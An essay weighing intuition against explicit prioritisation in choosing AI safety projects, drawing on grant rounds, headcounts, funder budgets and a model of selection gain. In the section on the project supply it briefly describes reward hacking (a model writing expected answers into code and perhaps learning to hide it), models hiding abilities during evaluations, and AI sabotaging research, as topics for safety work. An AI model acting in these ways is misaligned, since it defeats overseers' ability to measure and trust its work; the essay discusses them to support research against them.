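# Can intuition replace explicit prioritisation among AI safety projects?

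## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the field of research, policy and organisation-building that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field have proposed far more projects than they can carry out well, so funders have to choose which to support and researchers have to choose which to work on. They disagree about how methodical those choices need to be. Some would let experienced people follow whatever looks promising to them, while others want to compare projects openly before committing money or staff.

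One recent grant round gives an idea of the scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The UK government announced these first grants on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which put the whole fund at £27 million. AISI expected to open another round that summer, but its programme page, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

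A single researcher has even less capacity. In the July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, published by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he would like to see happen. (80,000 Hours gives career advice; Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and works at the AI company Anthropic.) Nobody can work seriously on more than one or two of the 39 at a time.

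The projects also differ widely. One item on Karnofsky's list is a technical project in which researchers deliberately train an AI model to deceive, then test ways of catching it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a policy project, a trusted system through which AI companies, other industries and governments would share reports of security incidents. A third kind of work is field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of the Pathfinder Fellowship, through which Kairos helps students build AI safety groups at their universities. The first project might produce a detection method, the second a working channel for reports, and the third some number of future researchers. The same grant could fund any of the three, and quite possibly the same person could work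 on any of them.

### Terms

Explicit prioritisation means comparing projects by stated criteria, so that others can check the reasons for a ranking or an allocation. In AISI's grant round, for example, staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals. AISI's announcement gives the criteria but no scores, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Another example is Gekker and colleagues' agenda, for which more than 20 leaders and experts helped to rank areas of AI security by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness. A written argument for funding one study ahead of another also counts, even without numbers, provided that a reader could identify which step they disagree with.

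Intuition is a judgement that someone reaches without stated steps, usually by recognising a pattern from experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt Herbert Simon's account, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, and the memory provides the answer. The expert often cannot say what the cue was. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, ran through it in their heads and went ahead if it seemed to work, without comparing it with other options. People often call a researcher's intuition about which questions and methods will prove fruitful "research taste".

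In practice, intuition and explicit prioritisation overlap. A reviewer who gives a proposal four out of five for feasibility probably chose the number by intuition, but a colleague can see the score and dispute it.

Capacity is the researcher time, mentoring, money and computing power available for projects in a given period. These resources are not freely interchangeable. For example, a larger grant cannot produce an experienced mentor within a month.

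Marginal value is the good that the next unit of effort does, given what others are already doing. It can differ a lot from the importance of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five teams studying deceptive models together produce 100 units of value, and a sixth would raise the total to 104. Suppose also that nobody runs an incident-sharing system, and one team could build a system worth 10 units. The sixth team would do more good by building that system, even though the work on deception is worth ten times as much in total. Marginal value does not always fall from the start. A fellowship with half the staff it needs may achieve nothing until the other half arrives, so the later staff would add more than the earlier ones.

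Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same capacity. In the example, a team that joins the work on deception produces 4 units at an opportunity cost of 10. Even opponents of planning recognise the idea. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued against any central direction of research, but he thought that a scientist's choice of problem had "an economic character" because it aims at the highest result from limited intellectual and material resources. He wrote that scientists waste part of their ability on a problem that is too easy and all of it on one that is too hard.

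### Three levels of choice

A foundation chooses between causes when it weighs AI safety against malaria prevention or animal welfare. It chooses between areas within AI safety when it weighs technical research against policy work or field-building, and between individual projects when it decides which of two studies of deceptive models to fund.

*Doing Prioritization Better*, an essay about effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), divides prioritisation into ranking causes, ranking interventions within a cause, and ranking interventions across causes. Choosing between areas of AI safety and choosing between single projects both fall within a cause. The essay estimates that, across ten organisations, 89% of staff time for prioritisation goes to comparisons within a cause, 9% to comparisons of causes and 2% to comparisons of interventions across causes.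 The 89% is a poor guide to how much ranking of projects happens, because it includes nearly all the research staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose work the essay itself describes as research on threats from AI systems.

This section covers the choice between areas and projects within AI safety, not the choice between causes. Choosing between causes depends heavily on ethical questions, such as how much animals or future people count, and *Doing Prioritization Better* warns that debate at that level often sinks into "intuition-jousting". *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, an essay by a former organiser in the same movement, complains that research on comparing causes had made minimal progress in nearly a decade, but one of its points also applies within AI safety. Even if the best programmers should work on AI alignment, it does not follow that the best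 policy people should work on AI policy, because the right choice depends on what a person has to offer. Similarly, a funder and a researcher with a particular skill may rightly rank the same AI safety projects differently.

A careful ranking of projects can rest on an unexamined choice about which kinds of project to rank. The Alignment Project exists to fund alignment research, so its five criteria aren't used to compare a study with a fellowship or an incident-sharing system. Somebody had already chosen to fund research rather than those alternatives, whether by intuition or explicit comparison.

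### The case for intuition

The case for leaving these choices to intuition has four premises:

1. The field can pursue all or most promising projects.
2. Where it must choose, its members' intuition chooses well.
3. Their separate choices add up to a sensible spread of effort.
4. Explicit ranking would add too little to repay its cost.

This is a reconstruction from several authors, and none of them defends the whole of it.

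Karnofsky comes closest to premise 1. When the interviewer asked which work was overrated, he replied that most of what excites people in the field is "somewhat worth doing or worth a shot", and that he would like to "shovel" both people and money into alignment research. This is a judgement about merit, and a project can have merit even if nobody is free to work on it. He also thought that policy work, especially at the US federal level, was getting slightly more investment than it should, which is itself a minor form of prioritising.

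Karnofsky's career advice is relevant to premise 2. He argued that, beyond a certain point, an estimate of a job's impact becomes so noisy that a person learns more from asking where they would thrive. Polanyi similarly thought scientists should follow the "line of greatest excitement", because people become most absorbed in problems that are hard but within their ability.

Premise 3 has to be separate because good individual choices can produce a bad overall result. If every researcher correctly spotted the same best project and joined it, that project would have too many people and the next best would have none. Polanyi's answer was that scientists watch each other. He compared them to helpers working on a giant jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest in view of one another because they can all see what each new piece makes possible. Researchers adjust in the same way when they read each other's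 results, without anyone directing them.

Polanyi also gives an argument for premise 4. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked its committees to list neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it "so vague and trivial" that he refused to support it. But this is only one case, reported by someone who had thought the exercise pointless from the outset.

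### The opposing case

The opposing case denies each premise:

1. Capacity covers only a fraction of the promising projects, so taking one on means giving up another.
2. Intuition is not accurate enough to choose among them.
3. Separate choices leave some areas crowded and others nearly empty.
4. Explicit ranking improves the choices by more than it costs.

A defender of ranking does not need all four. The first and last are essential, but only one of the middle two is needed, because ranking has something to correct if either individual judgement or the overall spread of effort goes wrong.

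This case is also a composite. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* holds that people's intuitions about charity turned out to be very bad. That lends some support to the second denial, although charity donors are not experts judging work in their own field. On the third, 80,000 Hours reports that organisations struggle to hire good field-builders while most people with the right skills move towards research or policy. It counts its own career guidance as field-building, so it has a stake in the claim. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* argues for something close to the fourth, that people should identify the best interventions instead of settling for ones that "seem vaguely pointed" at a good outcome. The essay presents this argument as speculative and states just over 70% confidence that more such work should be done.

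An early version of the opposing case came from a grants programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, records that the institute recommended $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, to model where extra resources for AI safety would do the most good. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, the institute's article based on an interview with him, starts from "limited funding and too few researchers". It argues that trade-offs are therefore inevitable and that researchers must set priorities if the most important questions are to get attention.

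The article acknowledges that this is hard. If human-level AI were five years away, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making systems more transparent; if it were thirty years away, they could do more theory, but nobody knew how long it would take. Cotton-Barratt added that people are "nearsighted", so work aimed at distant scenarios may prove confused because researchers pictured the wrong kind of system. His colleague Max Dalton's mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress suited technical research better than strategic research, whose effects are harder to quantify. Someone who relied on such a model could easily favour the work it measured best.

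The article also concedes that "any additional AI safety research is better than none". This barely weakens the opposing case, because a project can be better than nothing and still use up a grant that would have achieved far more elsewhere. The claim may even be too generous. 80,000 Hours notes that some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development.

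However, the argument from scarcity is incomplete, because a shortage of money and researchers makes it necessary to choose but does not determine how. Someone who accepts everything in the article about limited resources can still reply that experienced people choose well by intuition. That reply depends on premises 2 to 4.

### Replacing and contributing

Most people who defend intuition claim less than the four premises together would establish. They want it to contribute to explicit prioritisation rather than replace it. Karnofsky, for example, advises people to go by personal fit and energy *after* they have gathered a set of options that all seem competitive, where it is not obvious which would have more impact. This requires some sorting by impact first. He also said that he would have firmer opinions about which jobs mattered more if the discussion got down to specific ones.

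Polanyi goes further, and held that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". Yet he expected scientific opinion to guide grants away from low-yield branches and towards growing ones, and he said scientists judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. That involves much comparison, some of it by stated criteria. He was also writing about science pursued for its own sake, whereas AI safety projects serve an outside purpose. He thought it impossible to steer science towards such purposes, though he allowed that scientists might willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency.

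The two claims need different evidence. Intuition contributes if it adds some information that the stated criteria miss. To replace explicit ranking, it has to handle every stage of selection, including the first cut from 800 proposals to 100, and leave its users with a reasonable spread of projects. A finding that experts' hunches beat chance would support the claim that intuition contributes, but it wouldn't settle whether intuition can replace explicit ranking.

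## Can the field pursue every promising project?

The first premise of the case for intuition is that the field can pursue all or most promising projects. If so, ranking them would matter little, since even low-ranked projects would get done. Whether the premise is true depends on how many people and how much money the field has, and on how much of each a project needs.

### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers were doing technical AI safety research and 500 were doing policy, governance and advocacy. The total of 1,100 was up from 400 in 2022. For each organisation, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called "an intuitive guess".

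The total is probably too low. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current count might need to go up by 50–100%. Much of the uncertainty is about AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly counted the safety staff at leading companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the result as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. McAleese counted only 25 people at OpenAI and 105 across all four. Hiring in the six months between the two counts may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. A total of 2,000 or more for 2026 seems quite possible.

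The money has grown faster than the headcount. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform for public grant proposals, covers 13 funders:

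| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | $138m | 11 |

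The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of the public grant lists of two of its funds, so it differs from the $351 million above. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Some commitments cover several years, and the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

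### The supply of projects

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that for years he could not tell people what to do about AI risk. He once published a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action because he had no actions to recommend. By July 2025 he had a list of 39 projects, and he stressed that these were only the ones he knew about.

Karnofsky thinks this changed because AI models are now capable enough to experiment on. One of his examples is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by appearing to complete a task, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program that should compute them. Researchers can tell the model during training that such shortcuts are fine, in the hope that training then won't reinforce disobedience, and tell it the opposite once people are using it. A team can try this and measure whether the model cheats less. He also wants people to test whether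 models can hide their abilities during evaluations, to build security that would stop AI systems from sabotaging research they carry out, and to stockpile better masks against pandemics.

His claim that this work is ready to start seems right for many of the technical projects, which have a clear goal and a way to tell whether they worked, but there may not be anyone free to do them.

Dividing McAleese's 1,100 people evenly among the 39 items on the list would give each item about 28, but most of those people already have other work, and many of the items are whole areas of research. Karnofsky said there were "a million things" to do with models deliberately trained to misbehave, and such work is only one part of the list.

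Grant rounds give a better idea of the number of separate projects. Besides the roughly 800 applications to AISI's Alignment Project, Manifund records 581 to a $1 million round at grantmaking.ai, which funded 33. It also records more than 100 to the first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which funded eight. (Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) Some of these applications were surely weak, and some people probably applied to more than one fund. Still, Coefficient Giving, the richest funder in the table, says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it expects to keep turning down even good proposals. That is strong evidence against the first premise.

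Other projects have had nobody apply to run them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues at Coefficient Giving knew of dozens of new projects that somebody needed to start. They included a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking that parties keep to AI agreements.

### When a project has enough effort

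Even if most important areas already have someone working on them, an area may need far more than one team. In a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens looked for neglected work and counted 77 organisations in the fields covered. Quick estimates suggested that getting safety ideas adopted, through work such as drafting bills and briefing officials, received less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens therefore recommended more of this work, even though some organisations were already doing it.

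The 10% figure is a rough estimate by someone who had three months and no background in policy. A small share also doesn't prove that an area gets too little investment, since drafting a bill may cost less than running experiments. Karnofsky thought policy work was getting slightly too much investment. To settle the disagreement, somebody would have to estimate what the next few people would achieve in each area.

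The answer depends heavily on how a project's results grow with the size of its team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has 12 free researchers and six promising projects, and that a team of four produces 10 units of value on any of them. The researchers could split into six pairs and cover every project, or form three teams of four and drop three projects. The table shows the total value in two cases.

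| How results grow with the team | Six pairs | Three teams of four |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than four people produce nothing | 0 | 30 |
| The first two people produce 8 units, the next two add 2 | 48 | 30 |

In the first case, trying to pursue all six projects achieves nothing, so somebody has to decide which three to drop. In the second, spreading out is clearly better and nobody needs to rank the projects. But with 20 projects, somebody would have to choose even in the second case, because 12 people make only six pairs.

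Some AI safety projects need a minimum number of people to be useful, but others don't. An auditing organisation with one employee is unlikely to carry out any audits, while one person can often find out in a few weeks whether an idea for an experiment is worth more time. Well over half of the active technical groups in McAleese's list have five people or fewer, and five have only one. The list doesn't show which of these groups are too small for what they are attempting.

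Funders seem to be acting on both patterns. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, an average of about $7,200 each. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is about 17 times everything BlueDot had given. A funder can make many small grants without much ranking, but not many grants of $160 million.

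### Which resource is scarcest

Money is less scarce than it was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, planned a first round of $15–25 million and now expects about $45 million.

Some good projects still go unfunded. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 projects but there was money for 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. At its average grant of about $30,000, funding them would have cost less than $2 million, a tiny fraction of Coefficient Giving's budget for the year. (Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so some may have received money later.) *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay addressed to individual donors, predicts that the expected new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and that large funders will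 pass over some neglected projects. That seems plausible, since the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarks that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

Staff time is the tighter limit for large funders. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of it is the main thing preventing the organisation from having more impact, even though a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Muehlhauser expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that without the hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Finding a founder and helping to plan a new organisation takes much more time per dollar than judging an application.

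Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and several readers doubted him. One extended McAleese's growth rate to get about 1,400 people in the field, assumed about 50 full-time grantmakers, and found only 28 people per grantmaker, which didn't suggest a shortage of grantmakers. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was too low and that the ratio should count everyone who could be doing this work if someone funded them. The reply is fair, but it makes the shortage hard to test because nobody knows how many such people there are.

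Another reader, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why they were still short if money was available. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several general reasons. Some groups are waiting for an investigation that his staff have no time to do, and some want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Others could do good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for its next grant. More staff would shorten the wait for investigations, but Coefficient Giving would still have to rank groups by how much good they could do with more money.

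Experienced managers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety tend to want to do research themselves. It also reports a lack of executives.

The evidence from fellowships is harder to interpret. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) suggests that fewer good researchers lack a supervisor than those rates imply. Of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, 804 got as far as applying to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take. MATS made 126 offers and put the rest on a waiting list, so the mentors had identified only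 63 more candidates.

MATS had already cut 1,187 applicants at the previous stage, partly to keep the number that mentors had to read manageable. Few of them would probably have been selected, since a wider review by MATS (2026) found that, of the applicants who did get through, mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers. However, in three earlier rounds the information in applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows' work, so the cuts could still have removed some people who would have done well.

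Plenty of people also offer to mentor, so mentors are not simply in short supply. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 would-be mentors and 57 who took part. *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, down from 1.7. Perhaps most mentors have time for only one fellow, in which case adding mentors expands the programme slowly.

Computing power is expensive, but money can mostly buy it. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $8,000 a month for computing and a stipend of $5,000. Access to the most advanced models is different. Karnofsky argued that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company that builds such models, and an outside team can't change how one of these companies trains its main product, however large its grant. (He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, as 80,000 Hours points out.)

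Experienced founders, research managers and grantmakers now seem to be the scarcest resource. Money helps to recruit them, but slowly. For example, Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving often hires grantmakers straight out of university, but can take only so many before it needs more managers to supervise them.

### Whether AI agents lift the limit

If the field is limited by a shortage of people, AI systems that do research could greatly ease that shortage. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky thinks that AI systems at roughly human level could do "millions of person-years" of work within months, at least a thousand times what the field's current staff can do in a year. His list of projects includes training AI systems specifically as alignment researchers.

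However, faster research wouldn't necessarily shorten the list of things to do. If agents mainly speed up the early stages, such as thinking of hypotheses, they could produce ideas faster than people can test them and check the results. But AI safety experiments often run entirely on computers, so agents might clear such a backlog faster than they could in a science that needs laboratories.

Agents may also need help with judgement. If they can run experiments but can't reliably tell whether a result is important, a team that gets 50 reports from them would still need someone experienced to work out which ones matter. Agents with better judgement would take up less of that person's time.

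Cheap execution could also be a reason to rank less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert needs an hour to judge whether an idea is worth testing. If an agent can test it for $50 and the expert can check the result in ten minutes, it makes sense to skip the judging and test everything. Checking the results of 20 ideas would take the expert a little over three hours, compared with 20 hours to judge them all first. But if each result takes a full day to check, testing everything takes 20 days, and an hour spent weeding out a bad idea saves a day of checking.

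So the case for trying everything depends on how much work it takes people to check the results. This can be hard because, in Karnofsky's own example, a change in training that seems to reduce reward hacking may only have taught the model to hide it better. He thinks, though, that today's models are unreliable enough for researchers to put some limits on that possibility. AI can also reduce the work of ranking. MATS used language models to score its 2026 applications before mentors saw them, so the hour of judging in the example may shrink.

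Agents would probably help least with projects that depend on trust between people. An agent could write most of the software for a system for sharing security incident reports, but somebody would still have to persuade rival companies to contribute to it.

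## How much it matters which projects are chosen

The field can't carry out every promising project, and how much care it should take in choosing depends on how much the projects differ in value. If they are all about equally good, drawing lots would work nearly as well as convening a panel of experts, but if a few are worth many times the rest, missing those would be a serious loss.

### Heavy tails

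In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few items are worth many times the typical one. Wealth is distributed this way, and the richest of 100 people may own more than the other 99 put together. Height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest of 100 people is only a little taller than average. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

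Two heavy-tailed distributions, the lognormal and the power law, come up often in data on doing good. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows the normal bell curve. In a power law, the share of items worth more than x is proportional to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Lognormal distributions tend to arise when value is a product of several factors. For example, the value of a safety project might be the product of the size of the risk, the chance that the method works and the chance that AI companies adopt it. A project five times as good as another on each of these factors would then be 125 times as good overall.

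*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* expects the best AI interventions to be more than 100 times as effective "in expectation" as the median one. "In expectation" means averaged over possible outcomes, so the claim is about how good projects look beforehand and not only about which ones happen to succeed. The essay gives no data for the figure, and starts from the view, common in effective altruism, that causes differ even more widely in effectiveness.

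### Measured spreads in other fields

AI safety has no common unit for measuring results, so measurements of how much projects differ in effectiveness come from other fields. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) collects cost-effectiveness data from health, education, climate and social policy. One dataset covers 107 health interventions in poor countries. The median intervention saved 5 years of healthy life per $1,000, the mean was 23, and the top 2.5% averaged 250.

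| Interventions | Top 2.5% compared with the median | Top 2.5% compared with the mean | Spread (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries | 52 times | 11 times | 2.2 |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
| US social programmes with positive effects | 68 times | 16 times | 1.6 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times | 1.4 |

The spread s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of value, converted here from base-10 figures. When s is 1.6, about two thirds of interventions are within a factor of five of the median value.

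The comparison with the mean is the most useful one for a funder, because someone who picks at random gets the mean on average. Comparisons with the worst option sound more dramatic but are less useful, because the ratio of best to worst can grow without limit as the worst option's value approaches zero, and hardly anyone sets out to fund the worst option. For example, Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, noted that the least effective intervention against HIV/AIDS produced less than 0.1% of the value of the most effective.

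Even the comparisons with the mean probably overstate the differences, because errors in the estimates widen the spread. The interventions at the top of a list tend to be ones that were overestimated. In the health dataset, insecticide-treated bednets were estimated to save 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. By 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure for a leading bednet charity was about 6, which is 15 times less. 80,000 Hours attributes most of the fall to errors in the original estimate and some to the best opportunities running out. Bednets still ranked among the best options.

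Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates can make value look more concentrated in the top interventions than it is. *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* fits a power law with an α of 1.11 to 93 health interventions, though a lognormal distribution also fits. Its simulations show that if the estimates are typically off by 100%, the true α would be about 1.8. The top fifth of interventions would then hold about 49% of the total value, rather than about 85%.

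Some of the variation in results also could not have been predicted. 80,000 Hours gives the example of 1,000 people with lottery tickets. One ticket turns out to be worth a fortune and the rest nothing, but beforehand they were all equally good. After allowing for both problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in an area are 3–10 times as good as the mean. In a lognormal distribution, that corresponds to an s of about 0.5 to 1.3, which would make the best of 100 interventions roughly 4 to 25 times as good as the median.

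It is hard to say whether AI safety projects vary more or less than this. The datasets mostly leave out research and advocacy, whose results nobody can measure in a trial, and 80,000 Hours guesses that including such work would widen the spread by another 2–10 times. But narrower fields tend to vary less. The s is 1.6 for US social programmes as a whole and about 1.2 for criminal justice programmes alone. Two studies of deceptive models probably differ less than a study and a fellowship do. The projects that funders seriously consider have also usually passed some screening, which removes many of the worst. A ratio of 100 between the best AI safety project and the median is therefore possible, but the evidence from other fields doesn't establish it.

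*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) is the closest thing to a direct estimate. Six researchers judged, four years later, how much good nine grants had done. Many of them put most of the value on a single grant and thought several others close to worthless. One initially gave 71% of the total value to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, or about 6.4 times the value of the average grant.

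These estimates were still judgements, and they were unreliable. Five of the six researchers first estimated the grants' value by two different methods, and in many cases the two ranges a researcher gave for the same grant did not overlap. The grants also differed in size (one was $100,000 and another $1,145,000), so some of the spread in value may only reflect how much money each project received.

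### The gain from choosing well

A simple model shows how the spread in project value and the accuracy of judgement combine. Suppose the logarithm of project value is normally distributed with spread s, and a judge scores each project. The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the scores and the logarithms of the true values. The funder can fund a fraction q of the projects and picks those scoring above a cut-off t, measured in standard deviations above the average score.

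The gain depends on how much of the total value the funded projects hold. If every project counts equally, the average score is zero. If each project counts in proportion to its value, the better ones count for more, and the average score rises to r × s. The scores still form a bell curve of the same width around the new average. The share of total value above the cut-off is therefore Φ(rs − t), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Dividing by the fraction of projects funded gives the average value of a funded project relative to random choice:

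gain = Φ(rs − t) / q

With 100 projects and funding for 10, q is 0.1 and t is 1.28. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, so if s is 1.84, the best project is worth about 100 times the median project. If r is 0.6, then rs − t is about −0.18, and Φ(−0.18) is 0.43. The ten funded projects therefore hold 43% of the total value, so on average each is worth 4.3 times as much as a project picked at random.

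| Spread of values | Projects funded, of 100 | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.6 | Gain at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: best is about 100 times the median (s = 1.84) | 10 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Wide | 50 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Narrow: best is about 3.5 times the median (s = 0.5) | 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Narrow | 50 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Either | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accuracies in the table are illustrative. For a rough comparison, the MATS figures for how well applications predicted mentors' later ratings correspond to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6, but the mentors were rating people, not projects.

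Accurate judgement matters even when the field is not extremely short of capacity. With room for half the projects and a wide spread in their value, a judge with an accuracy of 0.6 does 70% better than random choice. Accuracy makes no difference when there is room for everything, which is why the case for intuition starts from the premise that the field can pursue all promising projects.

Spread and accuracy appear in the formula only as a product, so halving one cancels out doubling the other. A heavy tail alone therefore doesn't justify careful selection. Lottery tickets have an enormous spread, but nobody can predict the winner, so r is zero and the gain is 1. The formula also gives long-run averages, whereas in any single batch of 100 projects with a wide spread, one project may account for so much of the value that the result depends largely on whether the funder happened to include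 it.

### What a better ranking is worth

Ranking uses some of the capacity that could have gone to projects. Suppose a funder who goes by intuition has an accuracy of 0.3, and an explicit process would raise it to 0.6. If the process takes a fraction c of capacity and every funded project shrinks by the same fraction, the process is worthwhile if (1 − c) times the new gain is larger than the old gain. With the wide spread, the gain rises from 2.3 to 4.3, so the process is worthwhile if it takes less than about 46% of capacity. With the narrow spread, the gain rises from 1.3 to 1.6, and the limit is about 21%.

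If the funder instead keeps projects at full size and drops the lowest-ranked ones, the loss is smaller, because these are worth less on average than the others. The limits then rise to about 67% with the wide spread and 24% with the narrow one.

Real processes can take far less time than this. Sempere's experiment took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant, including his own time. At that rate, evaluating 100 projects would take at most about a quarter of one person's working year. If the ten funded projects each employ two people for a year, that is just over 1% of capacity. Raising accuracy from 0.30 to 0.32 would make up for that time even with the narrow spread.

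Applicants can easily spend more time in total than reviewers. If each of the 100 teams spends a week of one person's time on a detailed proposal, that takes about two person-years, or 10% of the capacity in the example. To make up for that, accuracy would have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.34 with the wide spread, or 0.43 with the narrow one. Some of the writing might be useful anyway, since a team has to plan its work. It also matters who the reviewers are. If they are the experienced grantmakers and research managers whom the field lacks most, an hour of their time is worth more than an hour of an average researcher's.

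All of this assumes that ranking makes judgement more accurate, which is an empirical question. If accuracy stays at 0.3, everything spent on ranking is wasted. Ranking could also reduce accuracy, for instance by favouring projects whose results are easy to count. With the wide spread, a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the gain from 2.3 to 1.8, before counting what was spent on ranking.

### Projects that depend on each other

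The model leaves out diminishing returns as more people join a project. It also gives each project a fixed value, whatever else the funder supports, but some projects are useful only in combination. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky imagined ten AI companies with similarly capable models. If only three of them protect their models from theft, there is almost no safety benefit, because a government that wants a model can steal it from one of the other seven. By contrast, each company that protects its models from sabotage adds one more source of reliable AI.

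Suppose ten projects would each protect one of these companies from theft. A funder who scores them one at a time would give each close to zero and reject all ten, even if protecting every company would be extremely valuable. The solution is to treat the ten as a single project and rank that against the alternatives. But the funder has to notice the connection first, and a form on which reviewers score each application separately could make that less likely.

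Projects can also overlap. If two teams propose similar tests for deception, both proposals may deserve high scores, but once one team has built its test, the other's adds little. The ten projects with the highest individual scores may therefore not be the best ten to fund together, so a funder should look at the whole set before making final decisions. This doesn't favour intuition over explicit ranking, because intuitive judgements of single projects can miss the same overlaps.

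### Projects that may do harm

The lognormal distribution contains only positive values, but real projects can have no effect or do harm. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?* quotes a 2008 estimate that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes have small or no effects, and that some have negative ones. Of the roughly 370 US social policies in the cost-effectiveness data, 19% left people worse off overall.

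Failures are harder to spot in AI safety than in social programmes. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* describes "hidden failure", in which a project attracts users, citations and funding but does no good, or makes things worse, without the people running it realising. Evaluators of a social programme can compare its participants with a control group, but nobody can rerun the next decade of AI development without a particular project to see what difference it made.

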